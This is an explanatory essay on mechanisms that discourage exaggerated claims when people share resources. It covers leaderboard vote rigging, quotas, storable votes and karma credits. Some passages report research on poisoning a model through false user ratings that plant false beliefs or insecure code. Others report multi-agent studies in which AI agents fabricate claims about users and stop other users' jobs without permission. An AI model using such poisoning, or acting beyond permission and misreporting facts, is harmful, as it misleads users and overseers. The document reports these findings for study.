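Researchers have measured false feedback more precisely on public leaderboards for language models. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a visitor asks a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site combines the votes into a ranking using the Bradley–Terry model, which most RLHF methods also use. A high rank brings publicity and can affect funding, so a company has a reason to vote for its own model regardless of which answer is better.

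Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated vote rigging on about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models. They found that a few hundred false votes could be enough to improve a model's rank. In one example, about 27,000 ordinary new votes raised a model one place, while their most effective tactic raised it 15 places. With a simpler tactic, gaining one place takes over 10,000 votes for a low-ranked model and over 20,000 for a high-ranked one, according to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025).

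Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues reported even larger effects in *Leaderboard Hacking* (November 2026). They expected these rankings to share the weaknesses of Borda count because Siththaranjan and colleagues had found a link between Borda count and the Bradley–Terry model. Their simulations used more than 100,000 past votes on 55 models and allowed up to 10,000 false votes.

| Result in the simulations | Size |
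|---|---|
| Largest gain from false votes alone | 20 places |
| Models that could gain more than ten places from false votes | 23 of 55 |
| Share of votes needed to gain two or three places | under 2% |
| Largest gain from combining false votes with other tactics | 45 places |

The other tactics involve choosing questions that suit the favoured model and adding models to the comparison. An ordinary member of a dinner group has no obvious equivalent to adding models, so the figures for false votes are more relevant.

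Both teams ran their simulations on stored votes rather than on the live site. Their figures therefore show how much effect false votes could have, but not how many people cast them. Real sites also have defences. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* describes leaderboards as potentially vulnerable if they lack bot protection and similar measures, which make an attack more expensive. Without any defences, one account could vote as often as its owner liked.

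A group assistant is harder to manipulate than a leaderboard in one way and easier in another. Its five members are known, so nobody can invent hundreds of extra diners. But each member supplies a fifth of the reports, whereas 2% of the votes was enough to move a model two or three places on the leaderboard. Someone who rigs a leaderboard acts out of self-interest, as an exaggerator does, but wants a product to look better in general, and the leaderboard doesn't compensate anyone for an earlier loss.

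### Sabotage through ratings

Some chatbot developers also use ordinary users' ratings to train their models. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one malicious user could change a model for everyone this way. Their simulated attacker could only write prompts and rate the answers, as any user can. The researchers trained small open models on the attacker's ratings mixed with ordinary feedback.

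In the main test, the attacker tried to make the model treat an invented animal called a wag as real. The attacker's ratings made up a tenth of 2,000 training examples. The model chose the false statement in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. It usually reverted to what it had learned earlier, and even when half of 10,000 examples came from the attacker, only 16% of the answers contained the false claim. Insecure code was easier to plant, appearing in 60% of the model's own solutions after the standard attack.

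Honest feedback from other users offered little protection. In a test with fake financial news, mixing 100 examples from the attacker with 10,000 ordinary ones produced the false answer 73% of the time, up from 34% before the attack. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the attack's success depends mostly on the number of malicious examples, because ordinary feedback is about other subjects and so does little to cancel them out.

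Honest reports may be a better check on exaggeration in a group of friends, since everyone is rating the same dinner. If one person calls the food inedible and four call it excellent, the assistant has some evidence that the complaint is exaggerated. But tastes differ, and the other four can't know how much the fifth person minded eating French food again. Their reports are about as irrelevant to that question as ratings of other subjects were to the fake financial news.

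The attack is sabotage, and people who only want a better dinner next week probably wouldn't submit hundreds of false ratings. Hillel and colleagues also tested models with only seven billion parameters and could not examine the safeguards of commercial systems. They showed that false ratings from one determined user can affect a model's training, but they did not measure how often real users submit false ratings.

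### Places where need buys priority

Real users have tried to influence older systems that give priority to people in need. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) describes two cases from large shared computing clusters. One search company gave users dedicated machines only if they could guarantee to keep them busy, so some users added infinite loops to their programs to keep the machines running without doing useful work. At Yahoo, jobs had two stages, each with separate capacity. One user noticed that first-stage capacity was scarce and disguised first-stage work as second-stage work.

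These are anecdotes, and the paper doesn't estimate how common such behaviour was. Many users innocently ask for more computing power than they need, for example because they don't know in advance how much a job will use. That can't explain infinite loops that people write to make a machine look busy. The loops also show that checking what people do instead of what they say isn't enough to prevent exaggeration. The company measured real activity, so its users ran useless programs, which wasted computing time that other people could have used.

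Medicine has a less clear-cut example. In October 2018, the United States replaced its three main priority levels for adults waiting for a heart transplant with six. A patient's level depends partly on their treatment, because intensive treatment is usually a sign of serious illness. A patient who needs a balloon pump to help their heart can qualify for the second-highest level. *Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers After the New Adult Heart Allocation Policy* (Parker et al., 2020) found that after the change, hospitals listed more patients with balloon pumps and fewer on drugs to strengthen the heartbeat, and requested more exceptions to the normal criteria.

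This would be expected if some doctors chose treatments partly to move their patients up the list. But the reform also changed doctors' medical choices by giving lower priority to many stable patients with long-term implanted pumps, which made temporary support during a shorter wait more attractive. Some hospitals may also have started treating severe heart failure more aggressively for unrelated reasons, and more requests for exceptions could mean that the new criteria missed patients who were in danger. National totals can't separate these explanations, because they don't show what each doctor would have done if priority had not been at stake.

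Even a doctor who has priority in mind may report everything truthfully, since the patient really has the pump and bears its risks. A friend who complains about a dinner takes no comparable risk, so false complaints could be more common than unnecessary treatment. But the stakes are far lower, and many people who would do almost anything to get a new heart might not bother to lie about a restaurant.

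### When everyone has their own agent

People increasingly let AI agents make requests for them, and an agent could exaggerate without its user knowing. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared how a limited resource was shared when a single agent served everybody and when each user had a separate agent that could message the others. The 77 test scenarios covered a research group's computing budget, a queue for merging code before a deadline, urgent appointments at a full clinic, and group bookings such as a shared food order.

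The table gives the results for two Claude models, as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| Code queue | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| Clinic | 71 | 84 | 65 | 74 |
| Group orders and bookings | 44 | 88 | 37 | 75 |

Separate agents did worse in every row, but not obviously because they exaggerated. In the computing test, many agents in large teams never acted. When the number of users rose from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents often competed more directly, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 did this about once every two runs, and Opus 5 never did.

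The clinic comes closest of the four to rewarding need, because an urgent patient could displace someone with a routine appointment. That gave agents good reason to exaggerate, but they often asked for too little. Among the urgent patients who missed their deadline, Sonnet 5's agents had offered 53% to 78% an alternative such as a waiting list or self-care advice. Opus 5's agents had booked 57% to 75% of theirs for a later day.

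Paliskara and colleagues did find many false statements in the group orders and bookings. They define a *fabrication* as a claim about a person, such as their health or wishes, that an agent presents as fact without any support in the information available to it. At least one appeared in 58% of the Opus 5 teams' runs and 53% of the Sonnet 5 teams'. Giving the agents house rules about consulting each other hardly changed this, with rates of 57% and 56%. The agents therefore often misreported facts about people, but several things stand between that finding and strategic exaggeration:

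- The definition covers any unsupported claim about a person, whether or not it helps the agent's own user.
- Some of the claims came too late to matter. Only 41% of Opus 5 runs and 39% of Sonnet 5 runs contained a fabrication before the agents placed the order.
- Claude Opus 5 identified the fabrications, and the researchers did not check its judgements against those of people.
- The researchers did not establish that fabrications caused the worse outcomes.

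Some people also asked for less for themselves. In one scenario, four colleagues share a $92 food order, and Darius, who has coeliac disease, asks the others not to spend the budget on the expensive gluten-free dishes because two side dishes are enough. The single agent followed requests like this about twice as often as the teams did. In the teams, the agent placing the order often hadn't yet read the message containing the request. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 runs and blocked checkout until that agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% without the block. This suggests that poor communication was a large part of the problem.

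Each run was also a single round, so no agent could gain by making it look as if its user had lost out in an earlier one. The single agent comes closest to an assistant that balances a whole group, but the researchers wrote the requests it received and did not make its users lie. Its advantage over separate agents might shrink if real users learned that the most dissatisfied person gets priority in the next round.

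## Can a limit on strong claims make people honest?

In most of the examples so far, people can exaggerate as often as they like. An assistant could instead set a fixed limit on how many times each person can say that a round matters a great deal to them. A false claim would then use up a chance that the person may need later. Economists call this *linking decisions*, because what someone says in one round limits what they can say in the others.

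### Two people and four dinners

Suppose Dana and Eli still want opposite things in every round, but some rounds matter more to them than others. Getting their way is worth 2 points in a strong round and 1 point in a weak one. This value is a person's *urgency*, and only that person knows it. Before each round, each says "strong" or "weak". Whoever makes the stronger claim gets their way, and a coin toss settles ties.

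| Round | Dana's urgency | Eli's urgency | Winner if both always say "strong" | Winner if both are honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | coin toss | Dana |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | coin toss | Eli |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | coin toss | coin toss |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | coin toss | coin toss |
| Expected points for each person | | | 3 | 3.5 |

Without a limit, both people always say "strong", because doing so adds 1/2 to a person's chance of winning whatever the other says. The chance rises from 1/2 to 1 if the other says "weak", and from 0 to 1/2 if the other says "strong". Since both say "strong", every round is decided by a coin toss.

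Suppose Dana and Eli may each say "strong" only twice. A claim still adds 1/2 to the chance of winning, so it is worth 1 point in a strong round and half a point in a weak one. If Dana moves a claim from round four to round two, Dana's expected total falls from 3.5 to 3. Eli faces the same choice, so both do best by being honest.

The limit exactly fits these four rounds because each person has two strong ones. If every round is equally likely to be strong or weak, people often won't have exactly two. Someone with three strong rounds has to call one of them weak, and someone with only one has a spare claim to use on a weak round. Over four rounds, this mismatch makes a person misdescribe 19% of them on average. The figure falls to 6% with 40 rounds and 2% with 400, because the share of strong rounds tends to get closer to half.

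### The theorem

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, proved that the idea works for any number of people and any finite set of possible preferences. Their method has three steps:

1. Choose a target rule, which is what the system would do if it knew everyone's true preferences. The target must be *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other rule would raise one person's expected benefit without lowering someone else's.
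2. Give each person a quota for every preference they might have. If a preference has probability *P* and there are *K* decisions, the person must announce it *K* × *P* times, rounded to a whole number.
3. Apply the target rule to the announcements as if they were true.

There is then an equilibrium in which people lie only as often as the quotas force them to. As *K* grows, the decisions approach the target. Someone who lies as little as possible gets close to their target benefit whatever the others do, and every other equilibrium gives people nearly the same benefits. The shortfall is of order 1/√*K*, so four times as many decisions halve it. (A later correction by Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, loosens the definition of approximate truthfulness but leaves the theorem standing. For bargaining between two people, *A note on linked bargaining*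 describes a refined version whose shortfall shrinks exponentially.)

The proof depends on the target being efficient. Once the quotas fix how often Dana says "strong", the only lies left are swaps, such as saying "strong" in a weak round and "weak" in a strong one. The others see the same mix of announcements either way, so a swap doesn't change what they can expect. If a swap helped Dana, a target with that swap built in would be better for Dana and no worse for anyone else, so the original target would not have been efficient.

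With three or more people, a group could still coordinate its announcements against somebody. Jackson and Sonnenschein therefore add a check for combinations of announcements that would rarely occur by chance, and replace those announcements with random ones. With this check, the gain from lying together also vanishes as *K* grows.

This is consistent with the impossibility theorems for strategyproof rules, which require honesty to be best in every situation. Quotas make people nearly honest when they can't predict what others will announce in a particular round. Quotas also require a lot of information at the start, namely how often each person has each preference.

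### Twenty strong claims in forty periods

Engelmann and Grimm (2012), in *Mechanisms for Efficient Voting with Private Information about Preferences*, tested a quota in the laboratory. People played the game in the table above for 40 rounds, earning 30 pence for winning a weak round and 60 for a strong one. The computer drew each person's urgency at random with equal odds. In one version, people could say "strong" at most 20 times. The other versions had no limit and tested whether a continuing relationship would keep people honest instead.

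The results below come from the 2008 version of Engelmann and Grimm's paper. Efficiency is 0% if the person who cares less always wins, 100% if the person who cares more always wins, and 50% if a coin toss decides.

| Version | Weak urgency reported honestly | Strong urgency reported honestly | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing partners, no limit | 7.0% | 97.2% | 52.4% |
| Changing partners, at most 20 strong claims | 85.7% | 84.9% | 87.2% |
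| Same partner throughout, no limit | 11.6% | 97.9% | 55.0% |
| Same partner, who learns the truth after each period | 5.6% | 98.8% | 52.4% |
| Groups of four who choose their partners, no limit | 30.9% | 93.8% | 62.1% |

The quota removed most of the exaggeration, but it also made people understate real urgency more often. Some had used up their strong claims, and others held back because they worried about running out later.

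The middle row is the most discouraging for a group that hopes to rely on trust. Pairs who stayed together for all 40 periods exaggerated almost as much as people with changing partners, and showing each partner the other's true urgency afterwards didn't reduce the exaggeration. Some participants overestimated their own honesty, underestimated their partner's, and then punished the partner for supposed dishonesty. These participants were strangers in a laboratory, though, and friends may treat each other better.

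Only 24 people, in three separate groups, played with the quota. The quota matched the odds exactly because the researchers had set those odds themselves. Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, describe this need to know the odds exactly as a weakness that bidding with redistributed credits avoids.

### When the quota doesn't fit

Real people differ in how often they have emergencies. Suppose a quarter of Dana's rounds are strong and three-quarters of Eli's are. Over 40 rounds, the averages work out as follows, ignoring lucky and unlucky draws:

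| Strong claims allowed | Dana's points | Eli's points | Total | Rounds Dana wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (coin tosses) | 25 | 35 | 60 | 20 |
| 20 each | 27.5 | 37.5 | 65 | 20 |
| 10 for Dana, 30 for Eli | 16.25 | 56.25 | 72.5 | 10 |

Equal quotas make both Dana and Eli misreport. Dana has ten spare claims to use on weak rounds, and Eli has to report ten real emergencies as weak. Even so, both do better than with coin tosses. Quotas that match their needs give the highest total, but Dana then wins only a quarter of the rounds and would be better off tossing coins. The theorem also allows targets that give Dana's claims extra weight, but the group has to decide how much one person's frequent emergencies should count against another's rare ones.

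People also have a reason to lie to get a larger quota. Suppose Dana and Eli both have 20 strong rounds, but Eli persuades the group to set Eli's quota at 30. Eli's expected total rises from 35 to 40 points, while Dana's falls from 35 to 27.5. Engelmann and Grimm recognise this problem in their example of coalition talks, where each party would claim to care a lot about almost everything. The exaggeration then happens before the first round, when the group sets the quotas.

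The theorem assumes that urgency in one round is independent of urgency in the next, which often isn't true. When urgency persists, a quota that would be fair over ten years can fail badly within one. For example, someone who is ill for 30 weeks may need the group to eat nearby every week, but a quota of 20 strong claims would run out with ten weeks to go.

Knowing other people's preferences causes a different problem. If Dana knows that everyone already wants the Nice Pub, Dana can say "weak", still get the pub, and save the "strong" claim for a date that doesn't matter much, which is free-riding again. The theorem rules this out by assuming that every round looks the same to Dana beforehand, so Dana can't tell which options will win without a strong claim.

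Sometimes people are unlucky and would do better by leaving. Jackson and Sonnenschein allow for this by letting anyone withdraw, but only from all the decisions at once. If people could opt out of single decisions, some could lie and then withdraw wherever the lie had backfired. When the decisions come one after another, people also have to care enough about later rounds to save strong claims for them.

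### Votes that people can save

A group can also limit each member's influence without asking how urgent an issue is to them. *Storable votes* (Casella, 2005) describes a committee that votes yes or no at every meeting, with each member receiving one new vote per meeting. Members can save unused votes, so someone who doesn't vote at the first meeting can cast two votes at the second. The idea came from European institutions such as the central bank's governing council, where countries need a way to defend what matters most to them without a veto over everything.

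The simplest case has two members and two meetings. Suppose urgency is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a member doesn't know in advance how urgent the second meeting will be. The best strategy is to vote at the first meeting if urgency is above 1/2 and save the vote otherwise. If one member saves and the other doesn't, the saver has two votes against one at the second meeting and wins. Each member therefore wins more often when the decision matters to them. They don't have to find the exact threshold, because if they share any threshold between 0 and 1, both have an expected gain.

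Casella proved that two members always gain on average, however many meetings there are, but three members can lose, especially over few meetings. People cast all their remaining votes at the last meeting whether or not they care about the issue, so one person with two votes left can force a coin toss against two people with one each. The gains become more reliable with more members, more meetings and fewer extreme preferences. The model assumes that urgency is independent from meeting to meeting, which Casella admits is "not ideal" for a central bank.

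Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006), in *An experimental study of storable votes*, tried a version on students at Caltech and UCLA. Groups of two, three or six voted on two or three proposals in a row. Everyone had one regular vote per proposal and a stock of bonus votes, and the computer assigned each person a value for every proposal. On average, the students achieved 93% of the gain over ordinary voting that was available to them. Nearly all the benefit went to the smallest groups:

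| Group size | Average gain in surplus over ordinary votes |
|---|---|
| 2 | 38% |
| 3 | −3% |
| 6 | 4% |

Most students cast more votes when they cared more, but few followed the strategy that theory predicts. With two people and two proposals, for example, they should either spend all their bonus votes on the first proposal or save them all, but many split them. The results still closely matched the predictions, which suggests that the system can help even when people don't work out the best strategy.

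However, the software didn't let anyone vote against the side they preferred, so the experiment shows only how people ration their votes. Storable votes also allow a milder form of free-riding. A member who is sure that a shared favourite will win can save votes and let the others use theirs, without saying anything false.

### Promised utility

Quotas treat every strong claim alike, however few the person has left. With *promised utility*, a more general approach, the system tracks how much benefit it owes each person in future rounds and lowers that amount when the person claims high urgency.

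Blanchard and Jaillet (2024), in *Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers*, apply this to a resource that only one person can have in each round, such as the right to choose the restaurant. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, measure how much people value the next round compared with this one. If the system owes a person *U*, it has to choose winners and new promises so that

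*U* = average of [(1 − γ) × *u* × *p* + γ × *W*].

Here *u* is the person's urgency in this round, *p* is their chance of winning it, and *W* is what the system will owe them afterwards. The average is over all possible urgencies. In the next round, *W* replaces *U* and the calculation repeats.

Now let *P*(*v*) be a person's average chance of winning after reporting urgency *v*, and *W*(*v*) the average new promise. Someone whose true urgency is *u* chooses the report that maximises

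(1 − γ) × *u* × *P*(*v*) + γ × *W*(*v*).

For honesty to be best, this must be highest when *v* = *u*. A higher report improves the chance of winning, so it has to reduce the promise. Blanchard and Jaillet give the exact reduction:

*W*(0) − *W*(*v*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × [*v* × *P*(*v*) − ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*v*</sup> *P*(*x*) d*x*].

In Dana and Eli's game, if Eli says "strong" half the time, a strong claim raises Dana's chance of winning from 1/4 to 3/4. That increase is worth half a point to Dana in a weak round and 1 point in a strong one. Making the claim should therefore reduce Dana's future benefit by between half a point and 1 point. If the loss is smaller, Dana exaggerates, and if it is larger, Dana keeps quiet about real emergencies. A well-fitted quota imposes about the right loss automatically, since a claim used now would have been worth half a point or 1 point later.

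The system also has to be able to keep its promises. It can't owe both Dana and Eli nearly every future round, and it sometimes has to let the person with less urgency win because it owes them more. This creates a loss compared with always choosing the person who cares most, and the size of the loss depends on how urgency varies. The table shows how fast the average loss per round shrinks.

| Pattern of urgency | Over *T* rounds | Over endless rounds |
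|---|---|---|
| Any pattern (upper limit) | 1/√*T* | √(1 − γ) |
| A few fixed levels, in most cases | 1/√*T* | √(1 − γ) |
| Spread smoothly over a range | about 1/*T* | 1 − γ |
| Frequent exact ties for the highest urgency | about 1/*T* | exponentially small |

Close calls help because the system can compensate someone with little overall loss by letting them win when another person cares only slightly more. Under the smooth pattern, fixed budgets can't do better than √(1 − γ), according to earlier work by Balseiro and colleagues that Blanchard and Jaillet build on. Adjustable promises therefore have an advantage over a fixed stock of claims when people are patient.

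Like the quota theorem, these results assume that the system knows how each person's urgency varies and that each round is independent of the last. They also apply to a resource that only one person enjoys. Someone who understates their urgency to earn a larger promise risks losing the round, which keeps them honest. That risk disappears when everyone shares the outcome and the winning option would win anyway, so using the same formula to choose a group's dinners would encourage free-riding.

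### Doing without known preferences

The mechanism in *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (Csóka, 2025) handles unknown needs by asking people to describe their own. Each person reports how their urgency varies, and the system then sets virtual payments and budgets to suit the reports. The mechanism guarantees a minimum benefit to anyone who reports honestly, even if everyone else conspires against them. This minimum is based on what the person would get if everyone had needs like theirs.

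In Csóka's example, three people compete for one item per round. The first person's value for it is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 14, the second's anywhere from 5 to 11, and the third's is always 8. Their minimums are about 3.67, 3.17 and 2.67 per round, which add up to 9.5. Always giving the item to whoever values it most would yield about 9.94 per round, which is enough to cover all three minimums.

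Without real money, however, the guarantee takes a very long time to become useful. Over *T* rounds, the first person's guaranteed total is

3.67*T* − 10.26 √*T* ln *T* − 13.25,

which stays below zero until about round 245. For a group that meets weekly, that is nearly five years. After 10,000 rounds it reaches about 74% of the full minimum. Csóka expects better techniques to shrink the deduction. The method can also cope with needs that persist from one round to the next, but the deduction is then larger. Its enforcement is harsh as well, because anyone who overspends a virtual budget gets nothing in later rounds.

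The guarantee gives each person a minimum they can always get by being honest, so nobody should settle for less, but it doesn't ensure that people will tell the truth. Csóka compares these minimums with the best that any system could do for everyone at once. No system could give all the participants more than 1.283 times their minimums, so the minimums are at least 78% of the best possible by this measure. Among systems that also give each person a fixed share of the rounds, they are at least 87% of the best possible.

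Doval and Smolin (2026), in *Calibrated Mechanism Design*, consider a system that has its own information and uses the same rule repeatedly. In their example, a seller gives a product away when demand is low and charges 1.5 for it when demand is high. A buyer who doesn't know the level of demand, and values the product at 1 or less, is willing to take part once. After one purchase the buyer knows the price and, if demand is high, never comes back. A mechanism is *calibrated* if people are still willing to take part and answer honestly after learning what repeated use reveals. An assistant shouldn't rely on its members not knowing how it treats claims, since they will see the results every week.

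Doval and Smolin also examine what a system gains by remembering one very patient person's past reports. It can punish someone whose reports have the wrong overall frequencies, such as a person who says "strong" 80% of the time when the true figure is 50%. It can't detect someone who says "strong" half the time but in the wrong rounds, so the rule itself has to ensure that people don't benefit from those lies.

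### Charging for claims or rewarding complaints

Quotas, storable votes and promised utility all make people give up future influence when they ask for more now. With the tallies that Dana and Eli used earlier, people could instead gain priority in the next round by complaining about the last one, without giving anything up.

Limiting strong claims removes the reason to exaggerate every time, but it gives up some of the protection that a satisfaction record offers. Under a quota, someone who makes a strong claim and loses doesn't get the claim back, and the same is true of votes in Casella's scheme. Equal allowances give people equal chances to be heard but don't make up for bad luck.

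A group might keep the complaints but limit their number. This would limit the damage, but it wouldn't make the complaints honest. A strong claim made before a dinner affects that dinner, so Dana does best by saving it for one that matters. But a complaint made afterwards affects the next dinner, so it helps Dana just as much even if the last one was excellent. With 20 complaints to use in 40 weeks, Dana would complain whenever the following week looked important, however good the food had been.

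## Can credits and karma make priority costly enough?

Unlike a quota, *credits* let each person decide how much future priority to give up for the current round. They are an artificial currency that people can spend only on priority within the system. In theory, credits work well for things that only one person can have, such as a time slot, as long as people expect to keep using the system. They work much less well when the whole group shares the result.

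### How karma works

*Karma* is a credit system that returns what the winners pay to the participants, so the total stays constant. Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2022), in *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources*, describe several versions. One of them works like this:

1. Everyone starts with a balance of karma.
2. In each round, people make secret bids that can't exceed their balances.
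3. The highest bidder wins, and a coin toss settles ties.
4. The winner pays their bid.
5. The system divides the payment equally among all participants, including the winner, and the next round starts with the new balances.

If *k*<sub>t</sub> is a person's balance in round *t*, *p*<sub>t</sub> is what they pay and *g*<sub>t</sub> is their share of the redistributed karma, then

*k*<sub>t+1</sub> = *k*<sub>t</sub> − *p*<sub>t</sub> + *g*<sub>t</sub>.

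Suppose Dana, Eli and Farah compete each week for one morning slot in a shared workshop, and each starts with 6 units of karma. A person's urgency is again the number of points they gain from winning.

| Round | Urgency (Dana, Eli, Farah) | Bids | Winner | Balances afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 1 | 6, 3, 0 | Dana | 2, 8, 8 |
| 2 | 1, 10, 1 | 0, 3, 0 | Eli | 3, 6, 9 |
| 3 | 10, 1, 5 | 3, 0, 6 | Farah | 5, 8, 5 |

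Dana spends everything on a slot that hardly matters and can bid only 3 when an urgent week comes. If Dana had bid nothing in round one, Eli would have won that slot for 3. Dana would then have had 8 units after round two, enough to beat Farah's bid of 6. By bidding high in round one, Dana gained 1 point and lost 10.

A karma balance works much like a satisfaction record, since people who keep losing build up karma. But the system calculates the balance from payments, not from reports of how people felt about earlier rounds, so a false complaint can't raise it.

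### Bidding in equilibrium

Dana's best bid depends on what the others bid now and on how useful karma will be later. Elokda and colleagues analyse this for a large population in which two randomly chosen people compete each time, like two cars that meet at a junction. In a *stationary Nash equilibrium*, nobody can do better by changing only their own way of bidding, and the proportion of people at each level of urgency and karma stays the same from round to round.

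They prove that at least one such equilibrium exists for every whole-number average balance. The proof assumes that people value later rounds somewhat less than the current one and that one person's urgency is independent of another's. Unlike the quota theorem, it allows a person's urgency to persist from one round to the next. It does not establish whether there is only one equilibrium or whether people would learn to reach it.

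The theorem also doesn't show how good the results are, so the evidence for that comes from computation. In the main example, people usually had an urgency of 1 and occasionally 10, and they could often see an urgent round coming. The researchers computed the equilibrium and simulated 200 people who each took part in 1,000 contests. When people cared a lot about the future, karma was nearly as efficient as a planner who knows everyone's urgency and always picks the more urgent person, and it distributed wins more evenly. People bid more when their need was urgent, and people short of karma bid nothing if they expected an urgent round soon.

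Karma did worse when people cared only about the present, because they bid everything they had. If the winner pays the loser directly, one person at a time ends up with all the karma, and everyone else's contests are effectively decided at random. Redistributing the payment to the whole population avoids the worst of this. At the other extreme, people who valued all future rounds equally bid one unit when their need was urgent and nothing otherwise. This was still efficient, but some people won much more often than others.

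These properties hold at an equilibrium, but they don't make karma strategyproof, because the best bid depends on what the others bid. A bid also doesn't reveal a person's urgency. Dana may bid 3 because the slot isn't important or because Dana has only 3 units left. Elokda and colleagues argue that the system doesn't need honest bids, because in their computations the slot usually goes to the more urgent person.

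Redistribution can even reward a kind of exaggeration. In an ordinary second-price auction, the winner pays the highest losing bid, and people do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. Berriaud, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *To Spend or to Gain*, point out that bidding this way is no longer always best when the losers receive part of the payment. Suppose Eli bids 6 for a slot that neither Dana nor Farah wants. If they both bid 0, Eli pays nothing. If Farah bids 3, Eli has to pay 3, and Farah gets 1 unit for pretending to want the slot. But if Eli bids less than 3, Farah has to buy it. Charging winners their own bids prevents this, but gives people a reason to bid no more than they think they need to win.

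Karma does remove the incentive to exaggerate the importance of everything. If a system compared people's stated urgencies directly, anyone could gain by multiplying all of theirs by ten. With karma, someone who treats every round as a crisis has to spread the same balance over more rounds. In *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025) connect this with Nash welfare, the product used to score the five friends' dinners in the first section. Multiplying one person's urgencies by ten doesn't change which allocation has the highest product.

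Under certain conditions, the allocation with the highest long-run Nash welfare is provably also a karma equilibrium. The conditions hold, for example, when a resource is so scarce that people get it only when their need is at its most urgent. The proof treats prices as constant and requires people's budgets to balance only on average, which suits a city better than a group of five. With several resources, such an equilibrium may not exist at all, because a few people who want only an unpopular resource could buy it for little karma every time and still accumulate more.

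### Budgets that run out

Other credit systems give everyone a fixed budget for a set number of rounds and remove the credits that winners spend. In a small example from the 2025 paper by Elokda and colleagues, a fast lane has room for half the drivers on each of two days, and each driver has one token. Drivers who want the lane offer their token, and a random draw decides who gets in if too many do. Only those who get in give up their token. Each driver's urgency is equally likely to be high or low each day.

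For a driver whose urgency is low on the first day, saving the token is worth least if everyone else does the same, because the chance of getting in on the second day is then only 1/2. If *h* and *l* are the values of getting in on a high-urgency and a low-urgency day, the saved token is worth (*h* + *l*)/4 in that case. This is more than *l* when *h* is more than three times *l*, so honesty on the first day is then best whatever the others do. When *h* is at most three times *l*, honesty is still an equilibrium, but it may not be the best choice if the others aren't honest.

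A fixed budget needs an end date, and someone who wastes their credits early can't recover before then. Karma can continue indefinitely, and people who have overspent can rebuild their balance by letting others win. But the strongest guarantees are for fixed budgets, because the proofs rely on opponents running out of credits.

Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer showed that a fixed budget of credits can imitate a system that uses real money. The designer estimates how much money each person would spend over all the rounds and gives them about that many credits. People then bid in repeated *all-pay auctions*, where everyone pays their bid whether they win or lose. According to *Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies* (Lin, Fikioris and colleagues, 2025), this method can reproduce the equilibrium outcome of any monetary mechanism, with an efficiency loss that approaches zero as the number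 of rounds grows. But the designer has to know how each person's urgency varies, and people have no protection if the others don't follow the equilibrium.

### A minimum that others can't take away

A *robust guarantee* is a minimum benefit that a person can secure by following a particular strategy, even if everyone else conspires against them. Researchers often measure it against *ideal utility*, which is what a person would gain if their fair share of the rounds consisted of the ones they value most. If five people have equal shares of 50 rounds, each person's ideal utility is the value of their ten best rounds.

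No system can guarantee everyone their full ideal utility, because people's best rounds sometimes coincide. Suppose each round has an independent one-in-five chance of being urgent for each of five people, and non-urgent rounds are worth nothing to them. The chance that a round is urgent for at least one person is 1 − (4/5)<sup>5</sup>, or about 67%, so even an all-knowing planner can give these people only 67% of their ideal utility on average. As the group grows, this limit falls towards 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%.

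Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer guaranteed 50% with a simple first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Their strategy bids a fixed amount in valuable rounds, so opponents know exactly how much to bid to win. *Online Resource Sharing* (Lin, Hall and colleagues, 2025) makes the bid random, which raises the guarantee to 2 − √2, or about 59%. It also proves that no strategy that always draws its bids from the same distribution can guarantee more than 60% in this auction.

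The paper on competitive subsidies gets past 60% by replacing bids with requests. People say only whether they want the round, and the system picks a winner at random from those who do. If *k* people ask, the winner pays

(8/3) × *k*/(*k* + 1) credits.

Each person starts with credits equal to their fair share of the rounds, so five people sharing 50 rounds would get 10 credits each. Someone who asks alone pays 4/3 credits, and the winner among three people who ask pays 2. In the long run, a person who asks whenever a round is in their own top fifth is guaranteed at least 62.5% of their ideal utility.

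The price makes this work. If *k* other people ask for a round that Dana wants, the chance that one of them takes it is *k*/(*k* + 1). When *k* people ask for a round that Dana doesn't, they pay a total of 8/3 × *k*/(*k* + 1) credits. They can't predict which rounds Dana will want, so they have to keep asking, and they have only about one credit for each round in which Dana doesn't ask. So they can block at most 3/8 of Dana's requests on average, which leaves Dana with at least 5/8. Lin and colleagues prove that if Dana runs out of credits instead, Dana has already won at least that many rounds.

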